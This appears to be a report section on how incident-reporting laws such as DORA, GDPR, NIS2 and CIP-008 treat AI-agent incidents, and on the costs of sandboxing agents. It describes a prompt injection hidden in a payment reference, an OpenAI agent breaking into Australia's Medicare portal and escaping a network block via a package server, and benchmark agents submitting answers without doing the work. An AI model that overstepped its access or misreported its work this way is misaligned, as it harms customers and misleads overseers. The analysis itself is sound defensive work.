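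DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A firm reports only major incidents. An incident is major if it affects critical services and involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. Without such access, it must affect critical services and pass at least two of six other tests:

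- more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions
- more than two hours' downtime in a critical service, or an incident longer than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- data losses that hurt the firm's business or its ability to comply with the law
- costs above €100,000
- damage to the firm's reputation, such as press coverage or repeated complaints.

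If a firm realises only after the first day that an incident is major, it has four hours from that point to notify the supervisor. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report a month after that.

NIS2 covers power companies, telecoms operators and hospitals, while banks report under DORA. The NIS2 reporting threshold is wider than the US banking rule's because it includes incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, even if no disruption has occurred.

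Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The number of people affects the assessment of risk, but there is no minimum, and one exposed medical bill can be enough to require notification.

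CIP-008 belongs to the same family of grid standards as the perimeter rule CIP-005. It requires a utility to report to the industry's information-sharing centre and, in the United States, to CISA. The report must say what the utility knows about the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intrusion got.

The UK's Communications Act sets no fixed number of hours for reporting an incident. Operators judge an incident's significance by how many people lost service, for how long, over how large an area and how it affected their activities. Ofcom's guidance calls for operators to report the most urgent incidents within three hours and most others within 72 hours.

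### Rules that are about to change

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but firms cannot report under it until CISA issues a final rule. The planned deadlines are 72 hours for substantial incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote that the rule might be taking shape after CISA's meetings with industry in June (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It was still unfinished on 21 September (Bright Defense, *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*, 2026). The rule would cover banks, utilities and telecoms operators, so one incident could require reports to two federal agencies.

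In Britain, a bank currently has to tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told about. In March 2026, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, finalised more specific rules on operational incidents. These rules apply from March 2027 and cover incidents, whether accidents or attacks, that disrupt services to customers or affect customers' data.

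The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the GDPR's reporting duty in its Digital Omnibus package. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would report only breaches likely to create a high risk. They would send reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA through one portal. Until the amendment is in force, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold apply.

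### When nobody meant any harm

DORA's test for malicious access assumes an intruder. The bank's own agent is allowed on the network, and if it exceeds its authority, there may be no person who intended the result.

Suppose the reconciliation agent finds an employee's password in a ticket and uses it to log in to the system that releases payments. If the agent was following instructions that a stranger had put in a payment reference, a malicious person has gained access through the agent. If it was only looking for a missing invoice number, nobody acted maliciously, and the bank has to check whether the incident meets two of the other tests. The bank can't distinguish the two cases from the payment system's login record alone.

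To find out whether the access was malicious, the bank has to search everything the agent read for hidden instructions, which could take longer than the 24 hours DORA allows for reporting. It is safer to treat the access as malicious until the bank has ruled out an attack. DORA lets a firm reclassify an incident that turns out never to have been major, so an early report does not commit the bank to an accusation.

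Other rules depend less on intent. The GDPR expressly covers accidents. UK telecoms law covers anything that compromises a network's availability, whatever the cause. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements* (Federal Register, 2021), in which US banking regulators explain their rule, gives a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as an example of a notification incident. Under NIS2, a firm must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, but it has to send the warning either way.

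CIP-008 falls between these. It covers a "malicious act or suspicious event", and an agent that tries passwords on a substation's control system is suspicious even if the utility itself started the agent. The utility could still persuade itself that the behaviour is a malfunction and therefore not suspicious. Utilities would do better to settle the question in advance, in the response plan that CIP-008 already requires.

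Criminal law is stricter about intent than reporting rules are. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. A firm may therefore have to report an event for which no one could be prosecuted.

### Failed attempts and near misses

US banking regulators considered a rule that would have covered more near misses. FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) shows that the original proposal covered "actual or potential harm" and any incident that a bank believed in good faith could materially disrupt it. The final rule dropped potential harm and replaced "could" with "reasonably likely". Under the proposal, a bank might have had to assess every injected instruction its proxy blocked, whereas under the final rule it can stop assessing an attempt once it has established that no harm occurred.

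CIRCIA also excludes near misses, which are events that imminently threaten a system but do not endanger it. Even so, companies complained that CISA's draft definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, because someone prevented it or it failed to materialise. The one-cent payment fits this definition. Firms may report near misses voluntarily, and banks may do the same for significant cyber threats under DORA.

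The grid standard is the main exception. FERC ordered NERC in 2018 to extend CIP-008 to attempts, partly because utilities had reported no incidents for 2015 and 2016. Each utility writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. This discretion is sensible because automated scanners probe almost every internet address all day, but it also lets a utility define attempts narrowly. A refused connection from the utility's own agent deserves more attention than one from the internet, because the agent is already past the outer defences.

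UK telecoms law requires an operator to report unauthorised access that puts a person in a position to cause a further, significant compromise, even if service has continued normally. An attacker who takes over an agent with a route to the management plane could be in that position before changing any settings.

Regulators have a reasonable case for collecting more reports of near misses. During OpenAI's July tests, a network control blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server. A regulator told of such attempts could warn other firms about the server. But thousands of reports about single blocked requests would make the useful ones hard to find, and a firm that had to report every blocked request might log fewer of them. Requiring firms to report only repeated attempts, or an attempt that got past at least one barrier, would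 avoid much of this problem.

### Four events with the reconciliation agent

The imaginary bank has customers in the United States and the European Union, so it must follow both sets of banking rules. The table entries for NIS2, CIP-008 and UK telecoms law are based on a similar agent that reconciles customers' bills at a power company or telecoms operator.

In the first event, the agent follows the instruction in the one-cent payment and the proxy blocks its request. In the second, the agent logs in to the payment-release system with the employee's password, reads the list of pending payments and changes nothing. In the third, it uploads a night's ledger entries to a file-sharing site that an engineer forgot to remove from the allowlist. The entries contain the names and account numbers of 4,000 customers.

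In the fourth event, the bank's managers have changed its process so that outgoing payments wait until the agent has finished its nightly report. When staff shut the agent down because of odd behaviour, payments stop for five hours.

| Rule | Blocked request | Entry into an internal system | Customer records sent out | Outage after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | No | Probably not | Usually not | Yes, if it affects a material portion of customers |
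| DORA | No | Yes, if malicious | Probably | Probably |
| GDPR | No | Perhaps | Yes | Rarely |
| NIS2 | Voluntary | If it could have caused severe disruption | If people could suffer considerable damage | If the disruption is severe |
| CIP-008 | If it was an attempt on a protected system | Yes, if the system is protected | No | No, unless an attack caused it |
| UK Communications Act | No | If it could lead to a significant compromise | No, but data protection law applies | If the effect on the network is significant |

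The blocked request remains unreportable only if no data left by another route. If a DNS lookup had already carried one customer's account number to the attacker, the bank would have to assess the risk to that customer under the GDPR. The conclusion would also change if the proxy had allowed four requests before blocking the fifth.

For the payment-release system, the duty to report under DORA depends mainly on whether someone planted an instruction. Under the GDPR, it depends mainly on what the list contained and whether the hosted model's provider had permission to process it. If the bank's contract with the provider covers such data, the risk to customers is probably low, and the bank can record the breach internally without notifying anyone. If the list showed payments to a clinic and the provider had no permission to process them, the bank should notify. In the United States, the bank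 may have nothing to report until its staff take the payment system offline to check it, which could itself cause a material disruption.

At a telecoms operator, whether an incident must be reported can also depend on whether it puts a person in a position to do harm. The agent is not a legal person, so its own access to the management plane may not meet this test. But an attacker who controls the agent is a person, and so is an employee who can read the passwords the agent collected.

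The leak of customer records may not be a notification incident under the 36-hour rule, because the bank's business continues as usual despite the actual harm to confidentiality. The bank would still have to tell its regulator, because guidance that US agencies issued in 2005 requires notice of unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. State laws may also require it to notify customers. Under DORA, the data loss probably meets one test, and the incident could easily meet a second if the customers live in two EU countries or the response costs more than €100,000. If an attacker got into the bank's systems to cause the upload, no second test is necessary.

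The bank might not have to file a GDPR notification if the file was strongly encrypted and the attacker lacked the key. It might also avoid notification if nobody opened the file before the bank deleted it, but it would need a reliable record of this from the file-sharing site because its own logs cannot show it.

Five hours without payments exceeds DORA's two-hour downtime threshold. If the outage also affects more than 10% of normal daily transactions, the incident is major, even though staff stopped the agent for a good reason. South Korea grants immunity for some outages during security work, but that immunity concerns penalties. If the bank had switched to the older matching program within 90 minutes, it would have stayed below the downtime threshold and perhaps the transaction threshold.

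The outage also gives staff a reason to delay a shutdown. Staff who see an agent behaving oddly at 2 a.m. may know that stopping it could lead to a report by morning, while waiting might lead to nothing. A tested fallback makes it easier to stop the agent early. The bank could also let payments continue without the nightly report, as it did before.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, received no warning for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

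| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email at 2.12 p.m. during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate |
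| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The dates of the notice to the Signals Directorate and the first contact with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Some accounts put the breach on 18 June because of the time difference with the United States.

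OpenAI had told the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the agent had difficulty obtaining the figure and took actions nobody had authorised. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account, then retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

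The case is more relevant to ordinary firms than the hacking exercises of the same summer because looking up a statistic is a normal office task. But the model was experimental and did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the breach is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same.

The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. In New South Wales, a crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool returned internal settings and logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. Under most notification rules, the institute would have had nothing to report, although Information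 Age's timeline shows that the agent turned to the Medicare portal immediately afterwards.

#### Who had to notify whom

Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the information, in this case Services Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. On those facts, Services Australia did not have to notify anyone under that law. It reported the incident to the Signals Directorate under the government's own arrangements for cyber incidents.

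OpenAI appears to have had no clear legal duty to tell Services Australia about the breach. Australia's critical infrastructure law sets reporting deadlines of 12 hours for critical incidents and 72 hours for less serious ones, but these bind the operator of the affected system, not OpenAI, which knew most about the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it responded. It had wanted to finish investigating before contacting agencies, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

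According to Fischer and Presta, California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define reportable incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta think no agent breakout so far has clearly met the definitions.

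The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable and warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance also includes cyber security breaches, but it is not binding. A bank does not take on this reporting duty merely by using a developer's model.

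The gap can affect banks too. If a bank's agent broke into a supplier's portal, the banking rules would mostly concern damage to the bank's own business. The supplier might have a duty to report the break-in but not know about it. The bank can close this gap by promising in its contracts to tell suppliers promptly about any unauthorised access by its agents.

#### What Australia proposes to change

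The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds OpenAI's initial disclosure of the breach inadequate in both timing and method. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious activity but were not designed for an incident like this one. Technical staff treated the email as a report of a flaw to fix, and nobody considered early on what it meant for policy. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

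On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber security incidents. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The offence would depend on the company's precautions, which would avoid the question of whether a model can intend anything. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and let third parties evaluate their models.

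These plans are not yet binding. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date, and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Any reporting rule will need to define "rapidly" as a number of hours from a stated starting point. If the deadline runs from the end of a developer's investigation, OpenAI's delay could happen again. A deadline that runs from the first credible sign of unauthorised access would have required a notice in August.

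Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email because staff checked the inbox once a day. A bank with the same routine could lose most of a 72-hour deadline over a weekend if its regulator counted from the email's arrival. The bank needs an inbox for security warnings that staff watch at all hours, and those staff need to know that a report about an AI agent may describe more than a software flaw.

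### Proving that an incident stayed contained

To show that the one-cent payment did no harm, the bank has to prove that no data left by any route. The proxy's record of a blocked request is not enough, because it shows only that one attempt failed.

| What the bank needs to prove | Records that support it |
|---|---|
| The limits were in force that night | A dated copy of the allowlist and the result of the connection test before the run |
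| No traffic went around the proxy | Firewall logs and the log of name lookups |
| No data left through a permitted service | The proxy's log of request types, paths and sizes, and the service's own account records |
| The agent entered no other internal system | Login and query records from those systems |
| Nobody had steered the agent | The runtime's record of everything the model read and every tool it requested |

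The systems must use synchronised clocks, or investigators may put events in the wrong order. The logs should sit in a store the agent cannot change, as banks are already arranging. Request sizes are useful because they can reveal a large upload to a permitted address without anyone reading its contents. Complete copies of requests would be stronger evidence, but they would also create a second store of customer data for the bank to protect.

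The model provider holds some of the evidence, such as records of any server-side web searches. The bank's contract with the provider should specify how long the provider keeps these records and how quickly it will hand them over.

In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company stated that the model had retrieved credentials. An agency that had taken the first email as proof that the model had not accessed credentials might have left the stolen passwords in use.

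Under data protection law, missing records are usually a reason to report an incident. The GDPR exempts an organisation from reporting only if it can demonstrate that a risk to people is unlikely. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is more explicit and presumes that impermissible access to patients' unsecured information is a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it. If the healthcare company with nine agents had no log of what a hijacked agent sent out, it could not easily rebut the presumption, and the hospitals it serves might have to notify patients within 60 days of discovery.

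DORA has a similar effect on suspected attacks, since malicious access counts if it *may* result in data losses. A bank would probably need complete logs to rule out a loss.

Under the US 36-hour rule, by contrast, poor logs can give a bank more time to report. The bank has to report only after it determines that an incident has caused actual harm and has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, material disruption. Poor logs may delay that determination, though examiners could still criticise the logs. A bank that also operates in the EU gains little from the delay, because it would have to decide whether to report under DORA and the GDPR anyway.

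The records also have to be kept long enough for an investigation to use them. The grid standard CIP-007 requires utilities to keep certain security logs for at least 90 days. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only that long, the entries from 19 June would have been deleted on about 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email arrived and five days before the agency contacted the company. The one-year minimum in South Korea's no-action letters would have preserved them.

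## What isolated execution costs

An allowlist that prevents theft can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Network limits also need maintenance and slow some agents down.

### How many tasks fail

In August 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI measured how much work agents lose under restrictions for the paper *Permission Denied*. They tested 12 coding agents, each a model combined with software to run it, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, which range from compiling a program to sorting financial documents. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three sets of limits.

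With no limits, an agent had administrator rights and could change any file and reach any website. The middle setting removed only the administrator rights. The strict setting also applied the 205-entry allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and closed the remaining routes to higher privileges. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages.

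| Model | Success with no limits | Without administrator rights | With all limits | Change in model cost, all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
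| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | +33% |

Every agent did worse and cost more under the strict setting. Success fell by an average of 14 points. Removing administrator rights accounted for 12 of those points, and adding the allowlist and file limits accounted for only about two more.

The allowlist alone might have lowered the score by more than two points, because some tasks ran into several limits at once. The researchers' check of each task gives a better idea of its effect. The benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict setting for 50 tasks. For another 32 it failed, but the researchers found a different solution that obeyed the rules. The network limit alone broke the original solution in 6 of those 32, file or privilege limits in 15, and a mixture in 11. Seven tasks had no permitted solution, only one of them because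 of the network limit alone.

The same check predicts where agents will struggle. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the noise. On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A bank can therefore replay a known solution with the limits switched on before it gives the task to an agent. The reconciliation agent should pass easily, since its allowlist contains everything it uses.

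Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. On the 82 tasks with a permitted solution, about 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong answers. A bank that sets its agent's time limit from tests on an open network may therefore set it too low. On two tasks that the researchers ran 100 times per setting, the median cost roughly tripled, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

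### What agents did when refused

About a third of the strict runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action. Network refusals were the most common type, affecting 500 runs and averaging 10.5 in each. An estimated 62% of them were repeat requests to a destination the proxy had already blocked in the same run. In one run, the agent retried the same destination 86 times. Agents did not retry after refusals that looked final, such as a message that a file was read-only.

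These figures do not show how often agents respected a refusal, because software that installs packages often retries automatically, and the records do not distinguish those retries from ones the model chose to make. The proxy also gave no reason for a refusal. A proxy that refuses immediately and gives a reason, like the one Zarov and colleagues built, might reduce repeated requests, but *Permission Denied* did not test one.

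A bank should worry more about agents reporting results without doing the work than about the repeats. In one task, agents had to download a dataset and count its tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The allowlist blocked the download, but in 13 runs the agent still submitted the correct number, probably because the model had seen it in training, and the benchmark's checker accepted it. If the ledger copy were unreachable, the reconciliation agent might similarly produce a plausible report without having read the ledger. The bank should accept a report only if the ledger copy's log contains the matching queries.

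### The overhead of stronger sandboxes

The healthcare company planned to run its agents in gVisor. Kata Containers goes further by giving each container its own virtual machine, and Firecracker is a stripped-down program for running such machines. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) compared all three with ordinary Docker containers on one computer.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Processor speed compared with Docker |
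|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 seconds | 100% |
| gVisor | 0.68 seconds | Almost 100% |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 seconds | Almost 100% |
| Firecracker | 2.4 seconds | 50% |

Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product. They think Firecracker's low speed probably came from how their setup used the four processors, so it is weak evidence of Firecracker's speed in general. Their start-up time also looks long compared with other figures. Northflank, a sandbox vendor, advertises about 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of extra memory per machine, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Moore and Zenla explain that they timed everything up to a running container, while the shorter figures cover only the virtual machine's boot.

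Software packages can add more delay than the sandbox itself. *Readie* (2026) traces much of the start-up time to downloading and loading packages. In 30.8% of the sessions it examined, agents needed new packages after their first turn. The reconciliation agent uses the same few packages every night, so the bank can build them into the sandbox's image.

Once the sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on the work. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, gVisor does not slow down calculations or ordinary memory access, but it does slow programs that constantly make requests to the operating system, such as web servers and programs that open many small files. gVisor's *Production guide* gives the same rule of thumb. In the forum thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), the gVisor developer Zach Koopmans wrote that the measurements behind the *Performance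 Guide* were about six years old and predated a much faster version.

More recent figures still vary a lot. Maiti reports that reading files in sequence takes 20–40% longer in gVisor, and Northflank, a vendor, reports 10–30% overhead for storage-heavy work. In Moore and Zenla's web server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. A script that compares two lists of payments is mostly calculation, so the bank probably wouldn't notice these delays.

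Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaCell* that Kata-style containers, which run inside virtual machines, were up to 50% slower on programs that access scattered locations in a large memory. The overhead grows when a bank runs these containers on a rented cloud server, because the server is usually a virtual machine already. Earlier research they cite found that running one virtual machine inside another increased start-up time by 114%.

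For most agents, waiting for the model takes much longer than any of these delays. *Airlock* (2026) describes an unusually strict design, in which a separate virtual machine holds the agent's keys and checks its file and network requests. Over 12 tasks, local work took 33% longer, 20.7 seconds instead of 15.5. The whole task took only 7% longer, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because the model accounted for most of the time. Recording each new connection in a tamper-proof log before it opened added another 4%. The tests ran on a cheap development board that imitated hardware not yet on sale, so the percentages are approximate.

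### When the sandbox costs more than the model

A firm usually reserves processors and memory for an agent's whole task, including the time the agent spends waiting for its model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *TideSand* that, on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, computing reserved this way made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

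Servers' share of the cost is likely to grow because model prices are falling faster than server prices. Li and colleagues compared list prices in October 2026 for models that solve at least half of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The cheapest one released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 cost $0.111. Amazon's prices for rented computing hardly changed.

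Much of the reserved capacity is wasted. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) cut the memory use of agents' Firecracker machines by 34–45%, mainly by reclaiming memory while the agent waited or after a tool finished. The agents' software took 1–5% longer to run. Li and colleagues' system also shares processors, and it completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as fixed reservations allowed on the same hardware.

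Isolation reduces throughput more for a firm that starts thousands of short-lived sandboxes. *Nanvix* (2026) tested a deliberately extreme case in which every request got a new sandbox. One server handled about 43 requests a second with Firecracker, about 9 with gVisor and more than 4,000 with ordinary, barely isolated processes. These figures come from the developers of a rival system. The slowdown matters to a bank that checks every card payment in a new sandbox, but not to one that opens a single sandbox each night.

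Firms that run many low-risk scripts may accept lighter isolation. *Sandlock* (2026) confines programs with restrictions already built into Linux. In preliminary tests, a database ran at nearly full speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed under Docker. However, the programs share the host's operating system kernel, as ordinary containers do.

### Three ways to supply the model

| | Public endpoint through a proxy | Private connection to a cloud | Open-weight model on the bank's machines |
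|---|---|---|---|
| Where ledger entries go | To the provider, over the internet | To the provider, over a private link | Nowhere outside the bank |
| Main cost | Tokens | Tokens and the link | Servers, power and specialist staff |
| Main weakness | The proxy must block strangers' accounts and unneeded services | The same | A weaker model, and hardware that is often idle |

The public endpoint is usually the cheapest, but it needs a credential proxy as strict as the one in SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues also put firewall rules outside that proxy, so that someone who took over the proxy still could not reach its host machine or private network addresses.

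A private connection adds a modest fee for an agent like this one. Cloud companies typically charge for it by the hour and by the gigabyte, and four million tokens of text come to less than 20 megabytes.

Running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, keeps the entries inside the bank, but the bank's costs are fixed however little the agent works. Suppose a suitable server costs $25 an hour, or $219,000 a year, including purchase, power and upkeep. If the reconciliation agent were its only user and ran for two hours a night, each working hour would cost $300. The same agent might use $18 worth of tokens a night on a hosted model, or about $6,600 a year. The server makes financial sense only if many agents share it. A bank in Seoul may have no other option without special permission, which is part of the Korean regulator's case against network separation.

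Open-weight models are also less capable than closed ones, and limits seem to widen the gap. In *Permission Denied*, GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol with no limits and 18.4 points behind with all of them. For Kimi K3, the gap grew from 11.6 to 19.5 points. Part of this may come from differences in software, since the open-weight models ran in a different program from OpenAI's. Newer models of both kinds have also come out since the summer, and Li and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November. A weaker model may be adequate for matching payments. The bank can check by giving each model a month of old ledgers whose mismatches staff have already identified.

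Providers' safety filters can interrupt agents that use hosted models, a drawback that token prices do not reflect. In *Permission Denied*, these filters interrupted 98 runs and ended 73 of them, mostly on security tasks. Anthropic's filters flagged 29.9% of requests to Claude Fable 5, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. An agent that matches payments should seldom trigger such filters, but one that searches a bank's code for flaws could do so often. A bank that has approved one model for a task should ask its provider when a different model might answer.

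### Staff time

*Permission Denied* counts spending on models, and Li and colleagues also count computing costs, but neither study estimates the cost of the staff who maintain the restrictions. Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests that the effort can be large, though that work covered far more than egress.

Reviewing exceptions takes the most time when an agent's work is unpredictable. A coding agent that met the average 10.5 network refusals in a run would create more tickets than reviewers could handle if each refusal opened one. If the bank grouped refusals by destination, and 62% were repeats, about four tickets would remain. The reviewer then has to find out what each site offers, whether strangers can upload to it, and whether an approved site has the same package. This could plausibly take an hour for a new destination, and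 a reviewer who spends only a minute is probably not checking these things.

Network restrictions need maintenance even when the agent never requests new access. The model's provider may change a hostname, a certificate on the proxy may expire, or updated software may contact a different server. Someone also has to remove old allowlist entries and confirm that the blocks still work.

The bank has to pay staff to practise the manual fallback even when nothing goes wrong. Staff who have not matched payments by hand for two years will be slow at it, and the older matching program may no longer read the ledger's current format. The bank would need a fallback even without egress limits, so only part of the expense is due to isolation.

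### A year of the reconciliation agent

The following estimate is for the imaginary bank, with a hosted model behind a proxy. All inputs are assumptions except where a source appears below. Staff cost $100 an hour, including overheads. The agent runs 365 times a year, and each run normally costs $20, of which $18 is for four million tokens at $4.50 per million and $2 is for computing.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
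|---|---|---|
| Reviewing blocked requests | 5% of runs, 60 minutes each | $1,800 |
| Matching by hand after a block stops a run | 6 nights, 8 hours each | $4,800 |
| Maintaining the allowlist and proxy | 4 hours a month | $4,800 |
| Attacking the limits to test them | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Practising the manual fallback | 4 people, one day a quarter | $12,800 |
| Additional tokens and computing | 14% more tokens, twice the computing | $1,650 |
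| Proxy servers and log storage | $200 a month | $2,400 |
| Total | | $32,250 |

The token price is the October list price Li and colleagues found for the cheapest capable model of November 2025. The 14% is the average cost increase in *Permission Denied* on tasks whose original solution still worked under the limits. Doubling the computing bill is deliberately pessimistic, because Airlock lengthened whole tasks only slightly.

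Staff time makes up 87% of the total, and practising the fallback is the largest item. If the bank would practise the fallback anyway, isolation costs it $19,450. Doubling the extra tokens and computing would add $1,650, so the bank has little reason to choose a weaker sandbox to save money on this agent.

The share of blocked runs matters much more for a less predictable agent. If a third of runs hit a block, as in *Permission Denied*, and the same proportion of those runs failed, reviews would cost about $12,000 and manual work about $32,000, raising the total to nearly $70,000. A broader allowlist would reduce that cost but give an attacker more places to send data.

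Either of two decisions outside the table could cost more than all the items in it combined. The estimate assumes that a blocked request waits until morning. Paying someone $100 a night to be on call instead would add $36,500 a year. Running the model on the bank's own dedicated server would add $219,000, less about $6,600 saved on hosted tokens.

Whether $32,250 is worth paying depends on how many leaks the limits prevent:

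```
break-even loss per leak =
    yearly cost of the limits
    / yearly chance of a leak that the limits prevent
```

Suppose attackers send the bank ten one-cent payments a year with hidden instructions. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic measured for single attempts, they have about a 1% chance of succeeding each year. Assume that each success would leak a night's ledger without the limits, and that the limits would prevent every leak. The limits then pay for themselves if a leak costs at least $3.2 million. That is about $800 for each of the 4,000 customers in the file, which is high for a leak of names and account numbers.

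If a single persistent attacker has a 5% chance of causing a leak each year, the break-even loss falls to $645,000, or about $160 per customer. Investigation, legal advice, notification and compensation could plausibly reach that. The 5% is the low end of Anthropic's result for attackers who could adapt, so it is probably too high for one who gets no feedback. If the limits prevented only half of the leaks, the break-even loss would double.

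The cost per agent should also fall as the bank adds more of them, because a second agent can use the same proxy and log store, and the same staff can test both sets of limits in one exercise. Each new agent still needs its own allowlist and fallback.
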